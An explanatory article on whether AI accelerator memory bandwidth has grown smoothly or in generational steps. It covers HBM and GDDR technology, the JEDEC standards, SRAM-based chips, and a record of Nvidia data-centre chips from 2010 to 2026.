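# Whether AI accelerator memory bandwidth has grown smoothly or in generational steps

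## What memory bandwidth is and what counts as a step

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic of machine learning, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies use accelerators to train AI models and then to run them. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 GB at two bytes each. To write an answer, the accelerator works through the weights again for every token (a word or piece of a word).

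Arithmetic units can only work on numbers stored right beside them, where there is little room. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), a survey by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a typical layout: a few hundred kilobytes of very fast storage next to the arithmetic units, then caches, then a main memory of dozens of gigabytes. Large models fit only in main memory, so the chip has to fetch some weights, multiply, and then fetch more. Fetching also uses far more energy than calculating. Patel and Singh put one 64-bit read from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. These are order-of-magnitude figures for an old manufacturing process.

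Memory capacity is how much data the accelerator's main memory holds, in gigabytes (GB). Memory bandwidth is the peak rate at which the accelerator moves data to and from that memory, in gigabytes or terabytes per second (GB/s or TB/s). Arithmetic speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. Chips run faster on shorter number formats, so a FLOP/s figure means little without its format. All of these figures are maximums. For training runs, Epoch AI cites a range of 20% to 70% of peak arithmetic speed.

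Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI developed with Broadcom to run models, has 216 GB of memory, up to 15.4 TB/s of bandwidth and up to 13.4 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). At that bandwidth, the chip needs about 14 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. In that time it could do about 435 operations on every 4-bit number it read. A model writing an answer for a single user does only about two per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling the FLOP/s would not produce the text any faster. Operators narrow the gap by serving many users at once, because the chip can then fetch a weight once and use it for all of them.

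Engineers express this trade-off with the roofline model:

attainable speed = min(peak FLOP/s, bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

Jalapeño's arithmetic and bandwidth limits are equal at about 870 operations per byte. Programs that do more operations per byte are limited by arithmetic, while those that do fewer are limited by bandwidth and gain little from more of any other resource. Reading a prompt (prefill) is usually limited by arithmetic, and writing the answer (decode) by bandwidth.

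In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Gholami, Yao and colleagues measured the effect directly by running two language models with largely the same configuration and the same total number of operations. BERT-Base processes a whole text in one pass, while GPT-2 produces text one token at a time. GPT-2 took significantly longer at every text length because it loaded far more data from memory for the same arithmetic. They ran one request at a time on an ordinary server processor, which favours this finding, and they acknowledge that large batches or long prompts can change the result.

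Memory bandwidth can also rise from one product to the next with little change in FLOP/s. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes Nvidia's H200 (2024) as essentially a memory-heavy H100 (2022). Both have the same processor die and nearly the same FLOP/s, but they differ in their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of memory dies stacked vertically and placed beside the processor in one package. The H100 has five of these stacks, while the H200 has six of a more advanced kind and runs models better.

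### The memory wall

The worry that memory would hold processors back predates AI accelerators, and the phrase "memory wall" comes from *Hitting the Memory Wall* (Wulf and McKee, 1995). The paper gives the average time a processor needs to get data as p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m, where p is the chance that the data is already in the fast cache, t_c is the cache's access time and t_m is main memory's. However good the cache, p stays a little below 1, so some accesses always go to main memory. Wulf and McKee assumed that every fifth instruction refers to memory, so once the average access takes longer than five instructions, a faster processor no longer shortens the job. With memory speed improving 7% a year and processor speed 80%, they calculated an average access of 1.52 processor cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. They said this prediction, like earlier forecasts of an end to progress,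 was "probably wrong too". They also said every remedy they knew of gave "one-time boosts", which delayed the wall without changing either growth rate.

The memory wall prediction was partly wrong. HPCwire (2008) noted that caches had grown from kilobytes to megabytes and become much more sophisticated, although accessing main memory still took roughly 100 times as long as accessing cache. Anton Ertl's *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, from TU Wien, disputed the assumption of a fixed miss rate. It argued that the number of unavoidable misses depends on how much memory a program touches and has little to do with how many instructions it runs, so a long job on a small amount of data speeds up with the processor. Ertl accepted that the gap between processor and memory speeds was widening and that some programs would become memory-bound. By his reasoning, running a language model is close to the worst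 case, because the program reads an enormous amount of data for each token and does little with each piece.

The 1995 note was about access time, or latency, but the phrase now usually refers to bandwidth. The two have improved at very different speeds. *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing* (Patterson, 2004) found that over 20 to 25 years bandwidth rose 120-fold to 2,200-fold across four technologies, while latency improved only 4-fold to 20-fold. Bandwidth has still grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit FLOP/s of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their bandwidth rose 17-fold.

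### Three shapes that a record can have

A one-time boost in bandwidth and a faster rate of growth can look identical when they first appear. The table below shows bandwidth in GB/s for an invented series of chips released two years apart.

| Year | Steady growth | Steps around steady growth | Change of growth rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 125 | 200 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
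| 6 | 800 | 500 | 800 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 2,000 | 12,800 |
| 12 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 51,200 |

In the steady column, bandwidth doubles with each chip. In the stepped column, increases of 1.25 times and 3.2 times alternate, so the two columns match every four years. A forecast of smooth doubling every two years would overshoot the stepped series by at most a factor of 1.6 and would be right over the long run. The last column matches steady growth until year 6, then quadruples with each chip. By year 12 the same forecast is too low by a factor of eight, and the error keeps growing.

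In year 8, the stepped chip has 3.2 times the bandwidth of its predecessor, and the chip in the last column has 4 times. You can't tell from those ratios alone which series has changed its growth rate, but you can once you include the year 10 chip. In an intermediate case, slow years never offset the jump, and growth resumes at the old rate from a higher level.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, measures such jumps in years. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* converts each new data point into years of progress at the earlier rate and subtracts the years that actually passed. If a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts counts ten years or more as substantial and a hundred as large. A burst that only makes up for a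 long stall therefore scores zero. The researchers adopt a faster growth rate as the new trend only after two jumps in a row.

A step is a rise between successive chips that is large compared with the growth expected over the time between them, and a discontinuity is a step worth many years of earlier progress. The 3.2-fold rises in the stepped column are steps. If bandwidth doubles every two years, each of these rises is worth about 3.4 years of progress in two years, which puts it 1.4 years ahead of trend, far short of ten. To be ten years ahead, a chip released two years after its predecessor would need 64 times the bandwidth. It would need eight times the bandwidth if the earlier trend were a doubling every four years, which is roughly what Epoch AI fitted to accelerator bandwidth up to 2023.

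The choice of earlier trend can matter more than the size of the jump. In year 4 of the stepped series, the only earlier chips have 100 and 125 GB/s, which implies growth of about 12% a year and puts the jump to 400 GB/s more than eight years ahead of trend. A jump by the same factor in year 12, measured against the whole earlier series, is less than two years ahead. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity as robust only if a researcher judges it a clear departure from an established trend, which is sensible but leaves a good deal to judgment when a series has a dozen points.

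### Why chips always look stepped from close up

Even the steady column looks like a staircase when plotted by month, because bandwidth stays flat for 23 months and doubles in the 24th. The same is true of anything companies sell in generations, since all the growth lands on release days. The steps become less visible as the period on the chart gets longer. They also shrink when releases are more frequent, since a chip released yearly needs only 1.4 times the bandwidth of its predecessor to keep the same pace. Patel and Singh report that the major vendors have now committed to roughly annual releases.

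So we learn very little from a flat stretch followed by a jump. It is more useful to ask how large the steps are relative to the trend, how regular they are, and how far ahead an outsider could have predicted them. A large step can be easier to predict than a small one if it appears on a published roadmap. Ma and Patterson list six generations of HBM, introduced in 2013, 2016, 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2026, each with a known maximum rate per stack, and vendors announce chips before they ship them.

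### Each chip, the record line, and all chips sold

The answer also depends on what one plots. Epoch AI's 2023 survey plotted 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023 by release date and fitted a line through the points. Cheaper, slower models lower the line and make steps harder to see, so it describes the typical accelerator in the dataset and can miss changes among the fastest ones.

The record line shows the highest bandwidth of any accelerator released up to each date. It never falls, and a new chip that is slower than the best existing one doesn't change it. AI Impacts uses records of this kind. The record line shows generational steps most sharply, but a single exotic chip can set it even if hardly anyone buys one.

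The total bandwidth of all chips sold is the number of each model shipped multiplied by its bandwidth, summed across models. Epoch AI calculates this by quarter for Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, and has put the total for chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million TB/s. This series comes closest to measuring the world's capacity to run models, though some shipped chips wait for a data centre or never reach one. It is also much smoother than the record line. If customers own a million of the 125 GB/s chips from the stepped column, and the maker ships 50,000 of the 400 GB/s chips in their first quarter, the record line rises 3.2-fold but the total rises by only 16%.

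### Why the shape matters

For its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts collected jumps in past technologies to judge how likely sudden jumps are in AI. According to a textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, the question matters because continuous progress gives people more warning of new capabilities and more time to prepare safeguards and rules.

Many forecasts rest on compute per dollar, which is a chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by its price. Epoch AI's survey found that it had doubled fairly regularly for machine-learning GPUs, about every 2.1 years. But if memory bandwidth is the limit, that trend measures an input already in surplus, and its smoothness is no evidence that AI output will grow smoothly. The common way of counting the world's chips also ignores bandwidth. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* converts every accelerator into H100-equivalents by its peak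 number of 8-bit operations, so an H200, which has the same processor die as an H100, counts for about as much regardless of its memory bandwidth.

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that the year ran from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, and that the 90% interval for the 4.6-fold figure is 4.2 to 5.1. Epoch AI's index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has a context of 262,000 tokens already stored and about 1,000 new tokens to process. By that index, one GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, equals eight H200s, but the next platform, VR200, improves on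 the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2.

Bandwidth alone does not account for these figures, because the index also includes memory capacity, links between chips and support for short number formats. The figures are also modelled, and in a check with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half of its calculated throughput. Still, an eightfold step followed by a 2.2-fold step is far from the steady column in the table, and peak 8-bit arithmetic rose far less from the H200 to the GB300.

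## Why bandwidth is built in steps

An accelerator's memory bandwidth is the product of three numbers, divided by eight to turn bits into bytes:

bandwidth in GB/s = number of stacks (or chips) × interface width in bits × pin speed in Gb/s ÷ 8

The interface width is the number of data wires between the processor and one memory stack or chip. The pin speed is how many gigabits each wire carries per second. Datasheets usually give a total width, which is the interface width multiplied by the number of stacks or chips.

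Nvidia's Tesla M40 used GDDR5, graphics memory that comes in separate chips placed around the processor on a circuit board. Smith (2015), in *NVIDIA Announces Tesla M40 & M4 Server Cards*, listed a total width of 384 bits and a pin speed of 6 Gb/s, which gives 384 × 6 ÷ 8 = 288 GB/s. NVIDIA's datasheet (2016) has the same figure. The Tesla P100, announced in 2016, had four stacks of HBM2 with 1,024 data wires each and a pin speed of about 1.43 Gb/s, which gives 4 × 1,024 × 1.43 ÷ 8 = 732 GB/s.

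From the M40 to the P100, the memory bus became 10.7 times as wide while the speed per pin fell by about three quarters, so bandwidth rose to 2.5 times its previous level. Matching that bandwidth with the M40's 384 wires would have required about 15 Gb/s per wire. NVIDIA's *Inside Pascal* (2016) calls the gain threefold, but the specifications in the same article give a ratio of 2.5.

Nvidia also sold a P100 with one stack fewer. Its total width was 3,072 bits and its bandwidth 549 GB/s, exactly three quarters of the full version's. It lost a quarter of its memory capacity as well, because capacity also depends on the number of stacks:

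capacity in GB = number of stacks × dies per stack × GB per die

The full P100 had 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 GB, and the smaller one 3 × 4 × 1 = 12 GB. Only the number of stacks appears in both formulas. Taller stacks hold more data but don't deliver it any faster. For instance, one update of JEDEC's HBM2 standard allowed stacks of 2, 4, 8 or 12 dies, all with the same full bandwidth.

### How GDDR and HBM connect to the processor

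Each GDDR chip has only a few data wires, so a wide interface needs many chips. NVIDIA's *Tesla K40 GPU Accelerator*, the specification of the M40's predecessor, lists 24 memory chips with 16 data wires each, or 384 wires in total. The memory clock runs at 3.0 GHz and each wire carries two bits per cycle, or 6 Gb/s, so the total bandwidth is 288 GB/s, the same as the M40's.

To widen such an interface, designers have to fit more chips, and the wires to reach them, on the board. Running the existing wires faster is easier. NVIDIA's *Tesla P40 GPU Accelerator* describes a later card with 24 chips and 384 wires, like the M40, but with a memory clock of 3.6 GHz. The P40 reached 347 GB/s, 20% more than the M40.

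HBM puts the memory much closer to the processor. The manufacturer makes thousands of vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, through each memory die, then stacks the dies and joins them with tiny beads of solder called microbumps. A one-gigabyte HBM2 die has over 5,000 vias, according to NVIDIA. A base die at the bottom of the stack passes data between the memory and the outside.

The stacks and the processor sit side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin sheet of silicon that carries the wires between them. Wires on silicon can be much finer than wires on a circuit board, so thousands of connections fit into a small space. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Announces Pascal-Based Tesla P100 GPU With HBM2* (2016) counts about 4,000 wires between the P100 and its memory, compared with 384 in the previous generation. The package is 55 mm square, and Yole Group's *Technology, Process and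 Cost*, a teardown of the P100, found more than 3,500 mm² of silicon in it. Samsung made the memory stacks, while TSMC made the processor and the interposer and assembled the package.

The slow pins also save energy, because a short wire at a low data rate uses less energy per bit than a long wire at a high one. In a product presentation of their company's own chip, Nvidia engineers Danskin and Foley said HBM2 delivers three times the bandwidth of GDDR5 for equal power.

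### What limits each factor

Pin speed rises in fairly small increments. Faster pins need faster circuits at both ends of the wire and leave less margin for timing errors, and memory makers improve these things a little at a time. Nvidia's V100 kept the four stacks and 4,096 wires of its predecessor, the P100. NVIDIA (2020) lists pin speeds of 1.41 Gb/s for the P100 (slightly lower than its datasheet implies) and 1.76 Gb/s for the V100, a 25% increase that raised bandwidth by the same proportion. Pin speed can also rise without a new processor. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces A100 80GB* describes an update that kept the A100's 5,120 wires and raised the pin speed from 2.4 to 3.2 Gb/s, which took bandwidth from 1.6 to 2.0 TB/s.

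Designers can only add or remove whole memory stacks, and each stack needs space on the interposer next to the processor. The A100 had five stacks, one more than the V100. The extra stack alone raised bandwidth by 25%, and pins that were 38% faster brought the total gain to 73%. The processor's full design had connections for a sixth stack, which would have added another 20%, but Nvidia sold the A100 with five active.

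Each additional stack adds a smaller percentage of bandwidth as the number of stacks grows. Going from four to five adds 25%, while going from 20 to 21 adds only 5%. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung teases new HBM5 with twice the performance of HBM4E* (2026) reports that TSMC expects packages with 20 to 24 stacks by the end of the decade. Designers could then adjust bandwidth almost as finely by changing the number of stacks as by changing the pin speed, though they may still prefer to add several stacks at once.

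The interface width of a stack changes least often and by the largest factor. Every generation from the original HBM to HBM3e had 1,024 data wires per stack, and HBM4 has 2,048. According to Tom's Hardware, widening the interface is generally a more energy-efficient way to add bandwidth than making it faster. But doubling the width also doubles the vertical connections, the bumps and the circuits that drive them, and it complicates the base die. According to NVIDIA's whitepaper, the P100's processor die has two 512-bit memory controllers for each stack. A processor with that design could use only half of a 2,048-bit stack, so a wider interface needs a new processor.

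Manufacturers can avoid the silicon interposer by using fewer data wires and running each one faster. In July 2026 JEDEC published SPHBM4, a standard for putting HBM4 memory on ordinary organic packaging material, which is cheaper than an interposer. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Новий стандарт JEDEC SPHBM4 забезпечить пропускну здатність рівня HBM4* explains that this material needs wider spacing between contacts, so the designers cut the data wires from 2,048 to 512 and sent four times as much data down each, or 32 Gb/s per wire at HBM4's basic rate. Total bandwidth per stack stays the same, but the wires can be longer, which leaves room for more stacks around one processor. Shilov (2026), in *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs*, presents the standard mainly as a way to lower costs. If chip designers adopt it, their bandwidth gains will come from adding stacks.

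The number of layers affects only capacity, and it is limited mainly by height. A stack can't be taller than 775 microns, as Jaesik Lee, who heads package engineering at SK hynix America, explained at the Hot Chips 2026 conference, according to Tom's Hardware. The packaging company grinds the processor and memory stacks down to bare silicon before attaching a cooling plate. A processor wafer is 775 microns thick, so a taller stack would stick out above the processor beside it. Fitting more layers into that height requires thinner dies and smaller gaps. SK hynix's 16-layer HBM4 stacks use dies of about 50 microns, with gaps half as large as in its 12-layer stacks.

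Heat adds to the difficulty. Thinner dies raise the proportion of oxide in the stack, and oxide conducts heat worse than silicon. Faster pins also concentrate more power in the same area. According to SK hynix, the thermal burden has risen 2.2-fold across the generations Lee showed. The height limit, however, is partly set by agreement. JEDEC kept it at 720 microns through HBM3e and raised it for HBM4, and the industry is now discussing 825 to 900 microns for 20-layer stacks.

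A large step in bandwidth usually comes from several of these factors changing in the same product. *InferenceX Articles* (2026), from the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the usual increase at two to three times per GPU generation. Doubling the interface width would account for a twofold increase. A threefold increase would also need, for example, 20% more stacks and 25% faster pins.

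### The JEDEC standards

Memory makers and chip designers have to agree on the number of wires, their positions and their speed years before a product exists, and they do so through JEDEC. The table below lists the generations of HBM. The years of introduction come from Ma and Patterson. The figures for HBM and HBM2e come from Tom's Hardware's *HBM3 Spec Reaches 819 GBps of Bandwidth and 64GB of Capacity* (2022), for HBM2 from TechPowerUp (2016), for HBM3 from ServeTheHome, and for HBM3e from Siemens (2026), which sells chip-design software. The HBM4 row comes from JEDEC's announcement on Business Wire.

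| Generation | Introduced | JEDEC standard | Data wires per stack | Pin speed (Gb/s) | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HBM | 2013 | JESD235 | 1,024 | 1 | 128 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | JESD235A, January 2016 | 1,024 | 2 | 256 |
| HBM2e | 2019 | JESD235D | 1,024 | about 3.6 | 460 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | JESD238, January 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 |
| HBM3e | 2023 | JESD238 | 1,024 | 9.2 to 9.8 | about 1,200 |
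| HBM4 | 2026 | JESD270-4, April 2025 | 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 |

Bandwidth per stack has risen by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2 with every generation. From HBM to HBM4 it rose 16-fold in 13 years, doubling about every three and a quarter years. This growth is steadier than the jump from the M40 to the P100 might suggest. If record accelerator bandwidth grows faster than this over the long run, the additional growth has to come from more stacks per processor.

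Up to HBM3e, all of the bandwidth growth came from pin speed. HBM4 then doubled the number of wires and lowered the pin speed from more than 9 Gb/s to 8. The change from GDDR5 to HBM2 also increased width and lowered speed, but by more. HBM3 divides its 1,024 wires into 16 channels of 64, and each channel can fetch different data at the same time. HBM4 keeps 64 wires per channel but has 32 channels.

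Maximum stack capacity did not change in the same way as bandwidth. Semiconductor Digest gives a maximum of 64 GB for HBM4, using 16 layers of 32-gigabit dies. Tom's Hardware's table gives the same maximum for HBM3 in 2022, although the 16-layer stacks it depended on did not yet exist. Shipping HBM3e stacks hold 24 to 36 GB, according to Siemens. Capacity and bandwidth can therefore change at different times, and a new chip can gain much more in one than in the other.

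Products do not follow the standards exactly. JEDEC's HBM2 standard allowed 2 Gb/s per wire in January 2016, but the P100 ran at about 70% of that. At the full rate, its four stacks would have delivered 1,024 GB/s, 3.6 times the M40's bandwidth. Instead, Nvidia's chips approached and then passed the original HBM2 rate over the next two generations, so the first step was smaller and the later ones were larger.

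Memory makers can also get ahead of JEDEC. The JESD235B update raised the official HBM2 rate to 2.4 Gb/s, or 307 GB/s per stack, but AnandTech's *JEDEC Updates HBM Spec to Boost Capacity & Performance* noted that Samsung and SK hynix already sold parts that fast, so actual performance changed little. The same thing is happening with HBM4, for which Siemens gives a range of 6.4 to 12.8 Gb/s. For HBM4E, the next version, Mujtaba (2026), in *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex*, reports a 12-layer, 48 GB stack with a claimed 4 TB/s, or about 16 Gb/s on each of its 2,048 wires. Tom's Hardware expects JEDEC's official HBM4E rate to be around 12 Gb/s.

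The step after HBM4E is less certain. Samsung aims to double HBM4E's performance with HBM5. Tom's Hardware considers it barely realistic to double the pin speed in one generation, so HBM5 would need a wider interface, perhaps 4,096 wires or a compromise of 3,072. Neither width is confirmed. The Tom's Hardware estimate of about 4 TB/s per stack looks low, because HBM4E's 2,048 wires would already carry 3.1 TB/s at 12 Gb/s, and doubling that would give more than 6 TB/s.

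Readers of JEDEC's announcement in April 2025, the year before HBM4's introduction, could calculate that a chip with six or eight HBM4 stacks would have up to about 12 or 16 TB/s at the standard's full rate. They could not know how many stacks a designer would use, or whether the pins would run below the standard rate, as the P100's did, or above it.

### How suppliers' parts become chips

A published standard doesn't guarantee that the memory works in a given product. Before a chip company buys a new kind of stack in volume, it tests samples from each supplier with its own processor, at the speed and temperature the finished chip must sustain. This is called customer qualification. Three companies, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the world's HBM, and a chip designer may qualify one of them months before the others.

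These tests are important because an engineer can replace a faulty memory chip on a circuit board, but not a stack bonded to an interposer beside an expensive processor. One bad stack could ruin the whole package. For the P100, Danskin and Foley described a process in which the processor and all four stacks had to be known to work before assembly. The manufacturer inspected the interposer only by eye.

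Chip designers start work before the standard is published. James (2025) writes that SK hynix shipped samples of 12-layer HBM4 in March 2025, a month before JEDEC published the standard, and that AMD, Nvidia, Google and Micron all contributed to it. According to Semiconductor Digest, a director at Nvidia chairs the JEDEC subcommittee responsible for HBM. Nvidia, the largest buyer of the memory, therefore helps decide what the next generation looks like and can design its processor in parallel.

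This overlap ties chip launches to memory launches. The P100, the first GPU accelerator to use HBM2, came out in the same year as the HBM2 standard, and the H100 came out in the same year as the HBM3 standard. A processor designed for a 2,048-wire stack has no memory to connect to until a supplier's HBM4 passes qualification, so late memory can delay the whole chip. The dependence is looser when the new memory fits the old connections. Siemens lists HBM3e as compatible with HBM3 controllers, and this compatibility helped Nvidia build the H200 around the H100's processor die.

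Because of qualification, capacity and bandwidth can also increase at different times. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that SK hynix's 12-layer HBM4 was in mass production while its 16-layer version, with 48 GB per stack, was still in customer qualification. Both have the same number of wires, so a chip designer can launch with the shorter stacks, get the full step in bandwidth, and add capacity in a later version. The number of stacks suppliers can deliver affects how quickly a new chip spreads more than it affects the chip's speed.

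### Memory on the processor itself

Some companies avoid the limits of HBM by keeping the model in SRAM, the fast memory that processors use for caches. SRAM sits on the same die as the arithmetic units, so it needs no interposer or external pins, and a very large number of short wires can connect to it. However, it takes up far more silicon per bit than the memory in an HBM stack, which leaves less room for arithmetic units.

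The largest of these chips is the CS-3, which Cerebras makes from an entire silicon wafer. According to SemiAnalysis, it has 44 GB of on-chip SRAM and 21,000 TB/s of bandwidth. That is about 330 times the combined 64 TB/s of the eight Nvidia B200 GPUs in a server. The CS-3 could read its entire memory in about two microseconds. OpenAI's Jalapeño, which uses HBM, takes about 14 milliseconds, nearly 7,000 times as long, but it has almost five times as much memory to read.

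The small capacity forces operators to spread a model over many chips. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of accelerator and found that the number needed to run Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, ranges from 2 to 576. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 GB, enough to fill more than three CS-3 wafers. The 576 are presumably chips from Groq, another maker of SRAM-based processors, because that number equals eight of Groq's 72-chip racks. Each would hold about a quarter of a gigabyte of weights.

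Spreading a model this thinly adds communication time, because the chips have to exchange intermediate results for every token. Golden and colleagues modelled the decode phase of the same model with a prompt of 128,000 tokens. Groq's chips were among the best options when the researchers assumed that communication took no time, but not when they included it. On individual operations at small scale, SRAM gave speedups of up to 300 times over Nvidia's H100. For the same silicon area, Groq's chips have about a ninth of the H100's peak arithmetic speed, while the CS-3 is roughly on a par with the H100.

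If the CS-3's SRAM counts as main memory, this one product raises the bandwidth record to 21,000 TB/s. That is more than 200 times the 96 TB/s that Tom's Hardware projects for packages with 24 stacks of HBM5 at the end of the decade, so no foreseeable HBM chip would set a new record. A series meant to describe the chips that run most AI models should therefore cover accelerators with external memory and treat SRAM-based chips as a different design with its own trade-off between speed and capacity.

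## The record from GDDR5 to HBM4

The memory bandwidth of Nvidia's data-centre accelerators, excluding SRAM-based chips, rose from 144 GB/s in 2010 to 19,200 GB/s in 2026. Epoch AI keeps data on more than 180 AI accelerators, but the table below lists only Nvidia's flagships because the steps are clearer without gaming cards and cheaper models. Dates are the calendar quarter in which customers first received each chip, usually some months after Nvidia announced it, and some are approximate. The growth column spreads each gain over the whole time since bandwidth last rose. The M40 added no bandwidth, so the P100's gain covers the two and a half years since the K40.

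| Chip | First shipped | Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Factor over previous chip | Growth per year | Capacity (GB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C2050 | 2010 Q2 | GDDR5 | 144 | | | 3 |
| M2090 | 2011 Q2 | GDDR5 | 178 | 1.23 | 23% | 6 |
| K20X | 2012 Q4 | GDDR5 | 250 | 1.41 | 26% | 6 |
| K40 | 2013 Q4 | GDDR5 | 288 | 1.15 | 15% | 12 |
| M40 | 2015 Q4 | GDDR5 | 288 | 1.00 | none | 12 |
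| P100 | 2016 Q2 | HBM2 | 732 | 2.54 | 45% | 16 |
| V100 | 2017 Q3 | HBM2 | 900 | 1.23 | 18% | 16 |
| V100S | 2019 Q4 | HBM2 | 1,134 | 1.26 | 11% | 32 |
| A100 40GB | 2020 Q2 | HBM2 | 1,555 | 1.37 | 88% | 40 |
| A100 80GB | 2020 Q4 | HBM2e | 2,039 | 1.31 | 72% | 80 |
| H100 | 2022 Q4 | HBM3 | 3,350 | 1.64 | 28% | 80 |
| H200 | 2024 Q2 | HBM3e | 4,800 | 1.43 | 27% | 141 |
| B200 | 2024 Q4 | HBM3e | 8,000 | 1.67 | 178% | 192 |
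| B300 | 2025 Q3 | HBM3e | 8,000 | 1.00 | none | 288 |
| Rubin | 2026 Q3 | HBM4 | 19,200 | 2.40 | 65% | 288 |

Bandwidth rose 133-fold in about 16 years, which is 35% a year or a doubling every 2.3 years. Epoch AI fitted a much slower rate, a doubling every four years, to 47 accelerators, partly because its dataset ends in 2023 and includes many chips that were not the fastest available at the time. Growth has also sped up, from a doubling about every 2.8 years between the C2050 and the H100 to about every 1.5 years between the H100 and Rubin.

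The annual figures mean little when two chips shipped only half a year apart, as the H200 and the B200 did. Comparing the first chip of each Nvidia generation with the first chip of the next is more informative. The V100 had 1.23 times the bandwidth of the P100, and the A100, almost three years later, had 1.73 times that of the V100. The next three steps were similar in size and came closer together each time, with an increase of 2.15 times for the H100 after 2.5 years, 2.39 times for the B200 after 2 years and 2.40 times for Rubin after 1.75 years. SemiAnalysis's rule of thumb of two to three times per generation fits these three steps but not the two before them.

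### Graphics memory, 2010 to 2015

Nvidia's memory bandwidth came closest to growing smoothly across the four GDDR5 cards from the C2050 to the K40. All four had 384 data wires, so Nvidia raised bandwidth only by running each wire faster: 3.0 Gb/s on the C2050, 3.7 on the M2090, 5.2 on the K20X and 6.0 on the K40. Bandwidth doubled in three and a half years, an average of 22% a year, and no single gain exceeded 41%.

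Bandwidth then stopped growing for two years. The M40's new processor could do far more 32-bit arithmetic than the K40's, but its memory ran at the same speed. GDDR5 had not quite reached its limit. Nvidia's Titan X, a gaming card released in March 2015 with the same processor as the M40, ran its memory at 7 Gb/s, for a bandwidth of 336 GB/s. Nvidia chose a slower setting for the M40, as it often did for server cards, because they run around the clock and need more margin for error. Even at the gaming card's speed, the M40 would have had only 17% more bandwidth than the K40.

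In March 2014, Nvidia told developers that Pascal, its 2016 generation, would use stacked memory. Anyone following its roadmap could therefore have expected a large step in bandwidth about two years in advance, though not its exact size.

In 2014 Nvidia also sold the K80, a card with two processors. Its total bandwidth was 480 GB/s, but each processor could read only its own half of the memory, at 240 GB/s, which is less than the K40's bandwidth. The table lists bandwidth per accelerator and leaves out the K80. Counting per card would add a 480 GB/s entry for 2014 and shrink the P100's step from 2.5 times to 1.5 times.

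### The move to HBM in 2016

Nvidia announced the P100 in April 2016. Its 2.54-fold gain is the largest in the table and came from the switch to HBM2's much wider memory bus.

AMD moved to HBM before Nvidia did, with the Radeon R9 Fury X, a gaming card released in June 2015 that had four stacks of first-generation HBM. Its 4,096 wires ran at 1 Gb/s each, which gave 512 GB/s. That was 1.6 times the bandwidth of AMD's previous top gaming chip, the R9 290X of 2013, which reached 320 GB/s over 512 wires of GDDR5.

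Counting the Fury X splits the industry's 2016 jump in bandwidth into two smaller steps, although each company's change in memory technology was abrupt. Bandwidth rose from 288 GB/s (K40 and M40) to 512 GB/s in mid-2015, a factor of 1.78, and then to 732 GB/s a year later, a factor of 1.43.

The Fury X arguably does not belong in a record of AI hardware, because it had only 4 GB of memory, a third of the M40's capacity. Each of its four first-generation HBM stacks held 1 GB. In 2015 the M40 was often the better choice for training neural networks despite its lower bandwidth, since a large network might not fit on the Fury X. However, AMD later sold the same processor to data centres as the Instinct MI8, also with 4 GB. Nvidia skipped first-generation HBM and waited for HBM2, whose stacks held 4 GB each in the P100.

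The P100's step was a little larger in practice than its specification suggests. Data-centre memory usually stores extra bits that let the chip detect and correct errors. On GDDR5 cards these bits took up ordinary memory, so a K40 with error correction on had 11.25 GB available out of 12, and reading them used some of its bandwidth. HBM2 has separate space for these bits, so the P100 lost no capacity or bandwidth to them.

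### Faster pins and more stacks, 2017 to 2022

The V100 followed in the third quarter of 2017 with 23% more bandwidth, all from faster pins. Nvidia's next data-centre generation came almost three years later. Nvidia released the Turing architecture in 2018, but used it for gaming and workstation cards and for the T4, a small data-centre card with GDDR6 memory and 320 GB/s of bandwidth.

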